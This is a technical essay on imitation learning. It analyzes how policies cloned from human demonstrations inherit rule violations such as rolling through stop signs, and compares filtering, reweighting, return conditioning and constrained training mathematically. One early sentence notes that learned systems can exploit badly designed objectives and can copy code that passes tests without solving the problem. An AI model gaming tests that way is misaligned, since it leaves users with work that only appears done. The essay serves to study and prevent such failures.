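# Learning from human demonstrations without inheriting the demonstrators' rule violations

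## How a policy trained on people comes to break their rules

Imitation learning teaches a machine a task from recordings of someone who can already do it. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, robot arms and language models, largely because showing a task is easier than specifying it. Almost any adult can drive to work, but hardly anyone could write a formula that scores driving correctly. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a robot can exploit a badly designed formula in ways nobody wanted. Each recording is called a demonstration, and the person or system that produced it is the demonstrator. Training turns the demonstrations into a policy, a learned rule that maps a situation to an action or, in a language model, a prompt to a response.

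Drivers speed and roll through stop signs, and programmers sometimes write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A policy trained on records of this behavior learns the misconduct along with the skill. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports speeding in more than 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, a large public collection of driving logs, and shows a case in which two planners (programs that choose a car's path) sped where the human driver had sped. Several remedies exist, and they differ in how much of the misconduct they remove and how much of the skill is lost with it.

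### What a perfect copy copies

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning: supervised training of a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. In the standard version the policy gives a probability to every possible action, and training looks for the policy π that minimizes

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)$$

where $x_h^i$ is the situation at step $h$ of demonstration $i$, and $a_h^i$ is the action the demonstrator took there. A policy that gave every recorded action a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A policy that gave a recorded action almost no chance would pay heavily for it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the same loss underlies language models, where the "action" is the next fragment of text. Nothing in the formula refers to a rule. Failing to predict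 an illegal action costs exactly as much as failing to predict a legal one.

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 recorded approaches to one stop sign, in similar traffic and weather. The driver rolls through in 900 and stops fully in 100. The imitation loss is lowest for a policy that rolls through with probability 0.9, so a policy that imitates the drivers perfectly breaks the rule nine times in ten.

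That result does not depend on the stop sign. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a learner with unlimited data and a free choice of function, trained on $k$ demonstrators who all meet the same situations equally often. The policy that minimizes the loss is then the plain average of the demonstrators' own action probabilities, $f_1$ to $f_k$. Now let $v(x,a)$ equal 1 if action $a$ breaks the rule in situation $x$, and 0 otherwise. The violation rate of the clone is

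$$V(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid x)\,v(x,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V(f_j)$$

because an average passes straight through a sum. Zhang and colleagues run this argument on reward and conclude that such a clone can never beat its best demonstrator. Run on violations, it shows that the clone breaks the rule exactly as often as its demonstrators do on average.

In theory, the equality also holds over a whole trip, which is a sequence of actions. Foster and colleagues show that cloning with this loss estimates the probability of entire trajectories, and that the gap between clone and demonstrator (measured as squared Hellinger distance) shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, provided the policy can represent the demonstrator. They stress that the demonstrator "is not assumed to be optimal", so another million approaches by the same drivers would make the copy more exact and leave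 the violation rate at 90%.

### Violations with other causes

An inherited violation is one that the policy commits because its demonstrators committed it. Other faults can look identical on a dashcam.

One cause is drift. Training covers the situations that the demonstrator reached, but on the road the policy's own small mistakes carry it into situations that nobody recorded, where it predicts worse and makes further mistakes. If it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, it has roughly an $\varepsilon H$ chance of making a mistake, and if it never recovers it may then act badly for up to $H$ more steps, so the expected damage can grow with $\varepsilon H^2$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the policy's inability to get back on track after a mistake. The severity of the problem is less settled than it once seemed,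 because Foster and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood loss can reduce the growth to linear when the demonstrator acts deterministically and the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

A policy can break the stop-sign rule without having learned to from a demonstrator, for example when the car drifts halfway into a junction before braking. The standard fix for this drift is DAgger, a procedure in which the policy drives, the demonstrator says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the policy is trained on those answers. If the demonstrator rolls through stop signs, the answers will include rolling stops, so DAgger could eliminate the drift without removing the inherited violation.

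A policy can also break a rule through misperception. It may have learned to stop at stop signs but miss one behind a branch. It may also have learned the wrong cue, which researchers call causal confusion. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists this among the persistent weaknesses of cloning. For instance, a policy that learned to brake when the car in front brakes will do well at red lights when it follows another car, but not when it arrives first.

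A policy can also break rules it was never given. A policy with no clock cannot obey a speed limit that applies only in school hours, even if its demonstrators always did. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem, in which a recorded path shows that the car stopped but not which traffic light or stop line governed the stop. Omitting a rule can even make a policy behave worse than its demonstrators. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which a toy car learned from an expert on a track where a pedestrian might suddenly step onto a crosswalk. When the experimenters imposed a limit on acceleration but no rule about pedestrians, the policy kept to the limit and hit more pedestrians than the expert had, because it could no longer brake hard enough.

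A crude way to sort these cases is to compare how often the demonstrators and the policy break the rule in the same situations. If drivers roll through a stop sign 90% of the time and the clone does so 97% of the time, something besides faithful copying must explain the extra seven percentage points.

Without the demonstrator's own record for comparison, we can only guess whether a clone inherited a violation or failed to learn the correct behavior. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) cloned an automated driving agent in CARLA, a driving simulator, and checked the clone against three provisions of the UK Highway Code. The clone kept to a safe speed on icy roads in only 43.6% of cases, which they attribute to demonstrations that break the rules. It never slowed as required for pedestrians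 with priority, which they attribute to a failure of cloning to teach a response that depends on context. But they describe the original agent as reacting to red lights and obstacles ahead, and don't mention it giving way at crossings, so the clone may well have inherited the second failure too. Only the original agent's record at those crossings could settle this.

The cause of a violation matters because most remedies work on the demonstrations. Deleting bad demonstrations or giving them less weight doesn't help if the policy breaks a rule because its camera lens is dirty or it lacks the speed limit. It may also make drift worse, since fewer recordings cover fewer situations. Checking the policy's actions as it runs can in principle stop a violation whatever its cause, but the check also needs correct information. In the experiment by Dagda and colleagues, the rule checker relies on a vision-language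 model to detect from the image whether a pedestrian is present, so an error by the model would also give the checker wrong information.

### Slips, local norms and justified exceptions

Inherited violations also differ in kind. Safety regulators have long sorted human failures by intention. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, separates unintended errors from violations, which are deliberate and usually well-meaning. Traffic psychologists use a questionnaire built on the same division. *Driving behaviour in adults with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* gives speeding and jumping a red light as examples of violations, and failing to check the mirrors as an example of an error. The division may be less well supported than its popularity suggests. According to *Network models of driver behavior*, the study behind the questionnaire proposed two separate psychological mechanisms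 as a hypothesis, but later papers cited it as proof.

Behavior cloning can avoid this dispute, because the data record drivers' actions but not their intentions. For a clone, any breach of the rule is a violation. The important questions are how common the breach is in a given situation and whether the demonstrator had a good reason for it.

Rare slips are easy to avoid copying. If many drivers each occasionally miss the sign, but on different days, stopping remains the most common action in the data. A policy that always takes the likeliest action, instead of drawing at random from its probabilities, won't reproduce the slips. Engineers call this low-temperature sampling, and Zhang and colleagues show that it works as a majority vote among the demonstrators. They trained a model on the games of chess players rated no higher than 1000, and at a temperature near zero it played at a rating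 of around 1500. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with 100 simulated experts who each knew as little as a fifth of the facts. The trained model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its likeliest answer, but stayed near the experts' own level when it sampled at the ordinary temperature of 1.

The vote helps only if the mistakes are independent. Abreu and colleagues make this point and add that people who lack expertise often share misconceptions. People can also share a habit of breaking a rule. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, calls this a routine violation when most members of a workplace do it. Its example is an office where everybody uses the fire stairs to move between floors, against the rules. Rolling through the stop sign is the same kind of habit, and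 the majority vote makes the problem worse because a policy that always takes the most likely action rolls through every time.

Some violations are justified, such as crossing the center line when that is the only way past a parked truck. NOPSEMA classifies these as situational violations, in which people judge that following the normal rule would be unsafe or would fail to get the job done. In a clearer case from the toy-car experiment, an expert brakes beyond the acceleration limit to avoid hitting a pedestrian, breaking one rule to follow a more important one. The paper argues against discarding such recordings because they show expert behavior in critical moments. A rule checker that doesn't allow for exceptions would mark the pass around the truck as misconduct. If every recording marked this way is deleted, the policy may only learn to wait behind the truck.

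### Four remedies and two measures

Any comparison of remedies has to measure reward and cost separately. Reward measures how well the policy does the task, and cost counts rule violations. A driver who rolls through a stop sign and crosses safely earns a good reward, perhaps a better one than a driver who stops, but also adds one to the cost. Combining the two into a single number determines how much reward it takes to offset a violation. In *Plan-R1*, a collision sets the whole score for that moment to zero, but obeying the speed limit is part of a weighted sum with comfort and progress, so enough progress could in principle offset a little speeding.

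Filtering deletes the demonstrations that break the rule, or only the parts that break it, before training begins. The policy then learns from what remains, which at the stop sign is 100 of the 1,000 approaches.

Reweighting keeps every demonstration but gives the bad ones less weight in the training loss. The policy can still learn to steer and watch for cross traffic from drivers who rolled through stops, but it may also learn to roll through them sometimes.

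Conditioning trains the policy on all the demonstrations, each labeled with its outcome, such as the number of rules broken. When the policy is used, an operator specifies a good outcome, and the policy should act as the demonstrators did when they produced that outcome.

An explicit constraint sets a limit on violations and enforces it with a penalty during training or a check that blocks actions when the policy is in use. The constraint can move the policy toward behavior that no demonstrator showed.

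All four need a rule checker, meaning a program, a classifier or a human label that marks whether an action broke the rule. Reward can't replace the checker, because a filter based on total reward, like the one Gammelli and colleagues describe, would keep a fast rolling stop.

The first measure of a remedy is how much it lowers the violation rate, the share of applicable occasions on which the policy breaks the rule. The rate counts only applicable occasions because including checks on other rules can hide a failure. The clone that never gave way to pedestrians still had an overall pass rate of 92.9%, since most of the checks concerned other rules.

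The type of test also matters. In an open-loop test, such as the one behind Dagda and colleagues' results, the policy predicts actions for recorded scenes, and its predictions don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine the situations it meets next. nuPlan runs closed-loop tests in 15-second simulations, where the surrounding cars either replay their recorded paths or react to the policy. Closed-loop results deserve more weight because, as *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) argues, accurate prediction on recorded scenes is necessary for good driving but doesn't guarantee it.

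The second measure is what is lost in reducing violations. A car that never drives has a violation rate of zero, so each drop in violations has to be reported with any loss of task success, speed or human-likeness, and with the amount of data discarded. Human-likeness affects safety because other road users plan around human habits. A driver who expects the car in front to roll through a stop sign may run into one that stops.

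## What each remedy does to the learned behavior in theory

Of the 1,000 recorded approaches to the stop sign, 900 are rolls and 100 are full stops, so the odds of rolling are nine to one. All four remedies change these odds by giving some recorded actions more influence than others, and one formula describes each of them.

Let $p(a\mid x)$ be the probability that a demonstrator takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and suppose that training multiplies the loss on each recorded action by a weight $w(x,a)$. With unlimited data, the loss in situation $x$ is

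$$-\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,w(x,a)\,\log\pi(a\mid x)$$

and the policy that minimizes it is

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{p(a\mid x)\,w(x,a)}{\sum_b p(b\mid x)\,w(x,b)}$$

This works for the same reason as plain cloning. Dividing the products $p\,w$ by their sum turns them into a probability distribution, and the loss is lowest when the policy equals that distribution. With only two possible actions, odds are simpler:

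$$\frac{\pi(\text{roll})}{\pi(\text{stop})}=9\times\frac{w(\text{roll})}{w(\text{stop})}$$

The remedies get their weights from different sources. None of them can help if no driver stopped at the sign, because multiplying zero examples of stopping by any weight still gives zero.

### Filtering and the errors of the checker

A filter gives demonstration data a weight of 1 if it passes the rule checker and 0 if it doesn't. With a perfect checker, the learned policy never rolls through a stop sign.

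Real checkers make mistakes. If the checker misses a share $m$ of the violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the compliant actions, filtering turns the demonstrators' violation rate $v$ into

$$v'=\frac{v\,m}{v\,m+(1-v)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the checker misses 10% of the rolls and never flags a full stop. It leaves 90 rolls among 190 examples, and the policy rolls 47% of the time. If only 50 of the 1,000 approaches had been rolls, the same checker would leave 5 rolls among 955 examples, or about 0.5%. To bring rolling down to 1%, the checker could miss almost one roll in five in this cleaner data, but only about one in 890 in the original data. A checker's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how well filtering will work. We also need to know how often the demonstrators broke the rule, because filtering is least effective against the violations that most people commit.

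False alarms make the policy roll more often. If the checker also flagged a fifth of the full stops, perhaps because a passing truck hid the car, only 80 stops would remain and rolling would rise to 53%. A second checker would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two checkers that each miss 10% of rolls would together miss 1%, leaving 9 rolls and all 100 full stops, so rolling would fall to 8%. But two checkers that use the same camera will tend to miss the same rolls. A checker that estimates speed from video will probably miss mostly the slowest rolls, so the policy will copy those, which is less dangerous than copying the fast ones but still illegal.

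Even with a perfect checker, filtering leaves less data to learn from. With 100 approaches instead of 1,000, Foster and colleagues' bound on the gap between clone and demonstrator is ten times larger. The filter also discards whatever the 900 rolling drivers did well.

The loss is much greater when a filter deletes whole trips. Suppose a driver breaks a rule one time in ten, independently each time. A trip with 20 chances to break it is clean with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. With 50 chances, the probability is 0.5%. Judging a trip by its average would keep more data but let some violations through. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) filter text this way, scoring every sentence or line and keeping a document if its average score is high enough. A long and mostly clean document can therefore carry a few offensive sentences into training.

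Step-level filtering removes only the offending moments from the loss. In the example with 20 chances, it would keep about 90% of them. But a violation often comes after the mistake that caused it. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 19 meters to stop. A driver who hasn't started braking that far from the line will cross it, but a checker that tests only for crossing flags nothing until the car gets there. If the filter deletes just the crossing, the policy still learns not to brake, and it then reaches the line at a speed for which it has no examples. The filter has to start removing steps no later than the last point at which the driver could have stopped.

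### Easy situations and lucky trips

Compliant examples may come from easier situations than the violations. Suppose that half of the 1,000 approaches had cross traffic and half had an empty road, and that drivers stopped 95 times for traffic but only 5 times on the empty road. The filter keeps all 100 stops, but only 5 come from the empty road, where drivers usually roll. In theory this doesn't matter, because the formula treats each situation separately and all 5 examples are correct. In practice, most other recordings of empty roads show cars that keep driving, so a network may learn to treat cross traffic as the reason to stop.

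Luck can also distort the filtered data. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies policies that imitate only successful trajectories, and points out that these trajectories succeed partly because of the actions taken and partly because of luck, which a policy can't re-create.

Removing every demonstration that breaks a rule may do little to reduce how often the learned policy breaks it. Suppose that 90% of drivers don't slow down for a crosswalk, that a pedestrian steps out on one approach in ten, and that drivers then yield only if they have slowed. A perfect checker removes the failures to yield, which are a tenth of the fast approaches, but keeps the other fast approaches because nobody was crossing. The ratio of fast to slow approaches falls only from 9 to 8.1, so a policy trained on the remaining demonstrations still approaches fast 89% of the time, and its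 rate of failing to yield drops from 9% to 8.9%.

According to Russo, this is the typical way for exact filtering to fail: it hardly changes the policy. It can't make matters worse. If "success" means a trip without violations, Russo proves that a policy that imitates the successful trips succeeds at least as often as the demonstrators did. The relative gain in each situation is at least

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the success probability across actions}}{\text{average success probability}}\right)^2$$

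a quantity that Russo calls action-influence. At the stop sign, the success probability is 0 for a roll and 1 for a stop, with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Action-influence is therefore 9, and the success rate indeed rises from 0.1 to 1, a relative gain of 9. At the crosswalk, action-influence is only about 0.001.

Russo also proves that action-influence equals a measure of how far the filtered policy has moved from the original one. Engineers can therefore compare the filtered policy with a plain clone before anyone drives with it, and if the two barely differ, the filter has done little to help. The theorem assumes an exact fit to unlimited data, though, so it doesn't account for the harm from discarding 90% of the recordings.

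### Reweighting and its temperature

Reweighting replaces the filter's 0 with a small positive number. A common choice is

$$w=e^{-c/\beta}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the action and $\beta$, the temperature, determines how quickly the weight falls as the cost rises. Let a roll cost 1 and a full stop cost 0. At $\beta=0.2$ a roll has a weight of $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067. The odds of rolling become $9\times 0.0067=0.061$, and the rolling share falls from 90% to about 5.7%.

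| Temperature β | Weight of a roll | Rolling share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 77% | 838 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 55% | 422 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 5.7% | 112 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.04% | 100 |

The last column uses the standard formula $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ to estimate how many equally weighted examples would carry as much information as the weighted recordings. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 recordings, but at $\beta=0.2$ they carry only about as much information as 112 equally weighted ones. When reweighting makes rolling rare, it loses nearly all of its data advantage over filtering.

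The two methods still differ where nobody complied. If every driver rolled through a junction, a filter leaves no examples of that junction. Reweighting gives all those examples the same small weight, which cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights. The policy still learns to steer through the junction, but also to roll through it every time.

Reward-weighted regression is the same method with a reward $R$ in place of the negative cost, so $w=e^{R/\beta}$. Korbak and colleagues include it among their training methods, along with advantage-weighted regression, which first subtracts an estimate $V$ of the expected reward, so $w=e^{(R-V)/\beta}$. If $V$ depends only on the situation, the subtraction doesn't change the target policy, because every weight in that situation contains the same factor $e^{-V/\beta}$, which cancels. At the stop sign, if a roll has a reward of $-1$ and a stop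 has a reward of 0, the average reward $V$ is $-0.9$. A stop then has a weight of about 90 and a roll about 0.61, and the roll-to-stop ratio is still $e^{-5}$.

Reward weighting and advantage weighting differ in how much each situation counts in training. Under reward weighting at $\beta=0.2$, a junction where every driver rolls through counts 0.0067 times as much as an open road where nobody breaks a rule, so a network of limited size may fit the junction poorly. Under advantage weighting, the two situations count equally.

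Other methods learn the weights without a written rule. One way is to collect a small set of trusted demonstrations and train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell them apart from the main dataset. If the classifier is accurate and sees equal numbers of both, its output $d$ satisfies

$$\frac{d}{1-d}=\frac{p_{\text{trusted}}}{p}$$

With this ratio as the weight, the policy learns to imitate the trusted drivers. If they roll through the stop sign 5% of the time, so will the policy. Using $d$ itself as the weight works less well. In this example $d$ is 0.053 for a roll and 0.905 for a stop, so the policy still rolls through 34% of the time. A discriminator also responds to every difference between the two datasets. If the trusted recordings all come from one city, it may score driving higher for being in that city as much as for being careful.

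Alternatively, an algorithm can estimate each demonstrator's expertise and give all of that person's recordings the same weight $e_j$. The clone's violation rate then changes from a plain average of the demonstrators' rates to a weighted one:

$$V(\hat\pi)=\frac{\sum_j e_j V(f_j)}{\sum_j e_j}$$

Weighting drivers by estimated expertise works if nine drivers always roll through stop signs and the tenth always stops, since the tenth can get all the weight. If all ten roll nine times in ten, no choice of weights changes the 90% rate. Even in the first case, an algorithm that mistakes agreement with other drivers for skill would favor the nine who roll.

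### Conditioning and violations that pay

Conditioning on the achieved outcome, or return conditioning, takes its weights from Bayes' rule. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data a request for outcome $g$ produces the policy

$$\pi(a\mid x,g)=p(a\mid x)\,\frac{P(g\mid x,a)}{P(g\mid x)}$$

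The weight of an action is thus the probability that the requested outcome follows it.

Suppose that 80% of the rolls and 10% of the full stops count as fast crossings. If the operator asks for a fast crossing, the odds of rolling become $9\times 0.8/0.1=72$, and the rolling share rises from 90% to about 98.6%. Fast crossings rise from 73% to 79%, as the operator asked. But because rolling saves time and the request didn't mention the law, the policy breaks the rule more often than its demonstrators did. Reward-weighted regression has the same flaw. With a reward of 1 for a fast crossing and $\beta=0.2$, it also raises the rolling share to about 98.6%.

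The obvious fix is cost conditioning, in which the operator also specifies a violation count. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for several outcomes requested at once. A request for a legal crossing gives every roll a weight of 0, so the policy always stops. A request for a crossing that is both legal and fast also gives every roll a weight of 0, but only 10 of the 1,000 recordings show such a crossing, so the policy has very little to learn from.

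Errors by the rule checker do as much damage when conditioning on success as they do in filtering. Russo notes that the policy obtained by conditioning on success also best predicts the actions in successful trajectories, so the two methods have the same target. If the checker labels a tenth of the rolls as legal, the policy rolls 47% of the time when asked for a legal crossing, the same rate as with filtering.

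Conditioning has the advantage that it can learn from the bad recordings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues observe that a policy trained on only the best 10% of trajectories learns nothing from the rest, while a conditioned policy can transfer what it learns from them. However, the conditioned policy has to learn a more complicated function. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using about 100,000 responses scored by a reward model. GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave average scores of 7.06 to the conditioned model, 6.45 to the starting model, 6.05 to the filtered model and 5.62 to the reward-weighted model. Human raters also preferred the conditioned model to the other three, but they ranked the filtered model above the starting model. The scores measure helpfulness,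 not violations, but they fit the idea that discarding data or reducing its influence can hurt performance.

### When the outcome depends on chance

Conditioning can fail badly when luck affects the outcome. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example. One action always pays 1, and another pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. If demonstrators choose both equally often, a third of the recordings that paid 1 are lucky gambles. A policy conditioned on a payoff of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, and more data will not correct this.

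Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that changing the request doesn't always help. In a numerical version of their example, a good action succeeds 99% of the time, but demonstrators choose it only 1% of the time. The usual action succeeds 1% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of all successes, so a policy conditioned on success picks the good action only half the time. They conclude that return conditioning reliably finds a near-optimal policy only when chance plays almost no part in the outcome.

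Brandfonbrener and colleagues' result is consistent with Russo's theorem, which guarantees that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measure the distance to the best possible policy, while Russo measures the improvement over the demonstrators. In the example, the demonstrators succeed about 2% of the time, the conditioned policy 50%, and the best possible policy 99%. For rule compliance, the success rate itself matters most, and a policy that fails half the time is unacceptable whichever comparison is used.

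Russo's guarantee also covers only the outcome that defines success. At the stop sign, it applies to fast crossings, which did become more common, but it does not prevent rolling. Setting the success threshold too high can even reduce the reward that the operator cares about. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5, with many very high and very low results. A moderately high threshold favors the reliable action, but a very high one favors the volatile actions because only they reach it often enough, and the average reward falls below the demonstrators'.

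How well conditioning works therefore depends on whether chance affects who breaks the rule. Paster and colleagues prove that a conditioned policy can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome provides no information about the random events along the way. Coming to a full stop almost perfectly meets this condition, because it depends on the driver. Yielding to pedestrians does not, because drivers who never slow down still have a clean record whenever nobody crosses. Conditioning the policy on "no failure to yield" would leave 89% of approaches fast, just as the filter did.

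*Skill or Luck?* (2024) divides a trajectory's return into the average return from its starting point, the effect of the agent's actions, and the effect of chance. Ideally, a request would concern only the agent's part. Paster and colleagues approximate this by grouping trajectories so that a trajectory's group reveals nothing about random events, and then conditioning on the group's average return. In their test on the gambling task, this policy earned the maximum of 1.0, while ordinary return conditioning earned −0.02. At the crosswalk, the method would ideally put fast and slow approaches into separate groups with average failure rates of 10% and 0%, and a request for 0% would produce slow approaches. However, the method depends on good grouping. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) criticizes a related method that conditions on a learned summary of the future, because the summary can still contain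 random events that the policy can't reproduce.

### Requests that the data cannot support

A conditioned policy also needs examples of what the operator asks for. The theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues bounds the shortfall between the requested return and the achieved one by

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that chance disturbs a step, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha$ is the least probability with which the requested return occurs in the demonstrations. The rarer the request, the weaker the guarantee. If the return never occurs, the Bayes formula divides zero by zero, and the policy's behavior depends entirely on how the network extrapolates.

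Long trips make this problem severe. On a route with five stop signs and drivers who stop one time in ten, independently at each sign, only one trip in 100,000 has no violation. A model asked for a perfectly legal trip would have almost no examples to learn from, even though every sign has 100 full stops per 1,000 approaches. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning in general can't stitch together the good parts of different trajectories, and that the number of recordings it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task even if nothing is random. Dynamic programming methods, which estimate the value of each step, can stitch these parts together.

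Labeling shorter stretches avoids much of the difficulty. If the label describes only the next junction, one recording in ten is an example of the right behavior. Language models seem to benefit from the same change. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence or line as good or bad worked substantially better than tagging a whole document.

Extrapolation sometimes works. Hu and colleagues got their best result by asking their model for a score of 5.0, although most of the training responses scored between −2.5 and 2.5. That's encouraging for chatbots, but an engineer would need much stronger evidence before relying on extrapolation in a car.

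Reward and cost requests can also conflict. If an operator requests more reward than any demonstration achieved at the requested cost, the policy might reach the reward and break the cost limit, or keep to the limit and miss the reward, with no way to know in advance which will happen. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this conflict by adding training examples that pair such requests with the best safe trajectory, so that the policy learns to give up reward before breaking the limit.

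### Constraints give the same weights with a chosen limit

Training under an explicit constraint aims to find the policy closest to the demonstrators' behavior that keeps violations within the limit. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the demonstrators' action distribution $p$, $\sum_a \pi(a)\log(\pi(a)/p(a))$, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more.

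Suppose the average cost $\sum_a\pi(a)c(a)$ may not exceed $\tau$. We attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to this limit and another, $\mu$, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ is zero:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}+1+\lambda c(a)+\mu=0$$

so that

$$\pi(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{-\lambda c(a)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. These are the exponential weights from reweighting, with $\lambda=1/\beta$. For a limit of 1%, the odds of rolling must be 1 to 99. Solving $9e^{-\lambda}=1/99$ gives $\lambda=\ln 891$, or about 6.8. In the terms of reweighting, this is a temperature of about 0.15, and the earlier choice of 0.2 amounts to a limit of 5.7%.

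Filtering belongs to the same family. As the limit on rolls approaches zero, $\lambda$ grows without bound and the weight of a roll vanishes. A filter whose checker misses 10% of the rolls has the same target as $\lambda = 2.3$, because $e^{-2.3}$ is about 0.1. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives the general theorem for language models. If every text must satisfy a rule, the closest distribution to the original model is the original with the texts that break the rule removed. If the requirement concerns an average, such as half of the texts mentioning a female character, the closest distribution is the original multiplied by exponential weights.

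The policy should also do its task well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximizing reward with a KL penalty yields the original distribution multiplied by the exponential of the reward. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) add a cost limit and obtain weights of $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, where they call $\lambda$ a shadow price for harmfulness. Expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so repeatedly halving the search interval finds the value that meets the limit. In the stop-sign example without reward, a multiplier of 5 leaves 5.7% rolling and 10 leaves 0.04%. The search then tries 7.5, which gives 0.5%, and 6.25, which gives 1.7%, and soon settles near 6.8.

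Setting the limit instead of the penalty matters most when breaking the rule increases the reward. Suppose a fast crossing again has a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The reward alone multiplies the odds of rolling rather than stopping by 7.6. With the old penalty factor of $e^{-6.8}$, the policy would roll 7% of the time. Keeping rolls to 1% requires a factor of about $e^{-8.8}$. A constraint makes this adjustment automatically, while a fixed temperature has to be retuned whenever the reward changes.

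The limit applies to an average, though, so the policy may break the rule more often in some places than in others. Suppose there is a second, equally busy stop sign where drivers roll through only 5% of the time. Under an overall limit of 1%, the policy would roll through the first sign about 2% of the time and the second about 0.01% of the time. People who live near the first sign would have reason to object. A separate limit for each place would solve this, but each additional limit needs its own multiplier and enough data to estimate it.

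### Enforcement where the policy actually goes

So far, reweighting with the right temperature could do most of what the constraint does. The two differ more over a sequence of actions. Weights based on each step's penalty don't account for where the step leads, so approaching the line too fast isn't penalized because no rule has been broken yet.

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) applies the cost limit to the situations that the new policy itself would reach. It solves for how often the policy should visit each combination of situation and action, while keeping the average cost over all these visits below the limit. Arrivals and departures must balance, which rules out visits to situations that the policy's own actions don't lead to. Dividing the new frequencies by those in the recordings gives a weight for every recorded step, and weighted cloning then produces the final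 policy. A fast approach to a stop sign receives a lower weight because of the violation that follows, so the method avoids the main weakness of step-level filtering.

However, the method has to estimate the cost of a policy that has never driven. Lee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues explain why errors are worse for cost than for reward. A reward estimate that is too high for every action still ranks the actions correctly. A cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms, because the method compares it with a fixed limit. If it is slightly too low, the policy breaks the limit, and if it is too high, the policy becomes more cautious than necessary. Lee and colleagues found that using the plain estimate led to violations, so they keep an upper estimate of the cost below the limit. They also found that staying close to demonstrators who broke the limit made it harder to comply, which is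 a problem for any method that keeps the policy close to the demonstrators.

A check while the policy is in use depends less on such forecasts, since it acts on what the policy actually proposes. The result depends heavily on what the system does after rejecting an action. Assume again that the checker misses 10% of the rolls. If the system rejects a roll and draws another action from the policy until one passes, the car rolls 47% of the time, the same as with filtering, because each new draw may be a roll that the checker misses. If the system brakes to a stop instead, the car rolls only when the checker misses the first proposal, which is 10% of 90%, or 9% of the time. The system can also brake where no demonstrator stopped, so a check with its own fallback can go beyond the demonstrators' behavior, which weights alone cannot do.

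For language models, Chittepu and colleagues sample several complete responses and select the one with the highest value of $r-\lambda c$. They show that, for methods that choose among complete responses, the multiplier $\lambda$ corresponds to the solution under a limit on expected cost. Using the same score to guide the text one fragment at a time is only a heuristic, because an exact calculation would have to include every possible continuation. If 90% of a policy's responses break a rule, all 16 responses in a sample of 16 will break it 19% of the time, and selection can then only choose the least bad one.

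### What a constraint has to get right

A constraint needs a correct rule, which can be harder to write than it seems. For example, a checker that requires zero speed at the stop line would fail a car that stops two meters before the line and then proceeds. Filtering and reweighting have the same problem when they use such a checker. But a constraint enforced during driving directly affects what the car does, so a wrong stop-line rule could make the car brake again in the middle of a junction.

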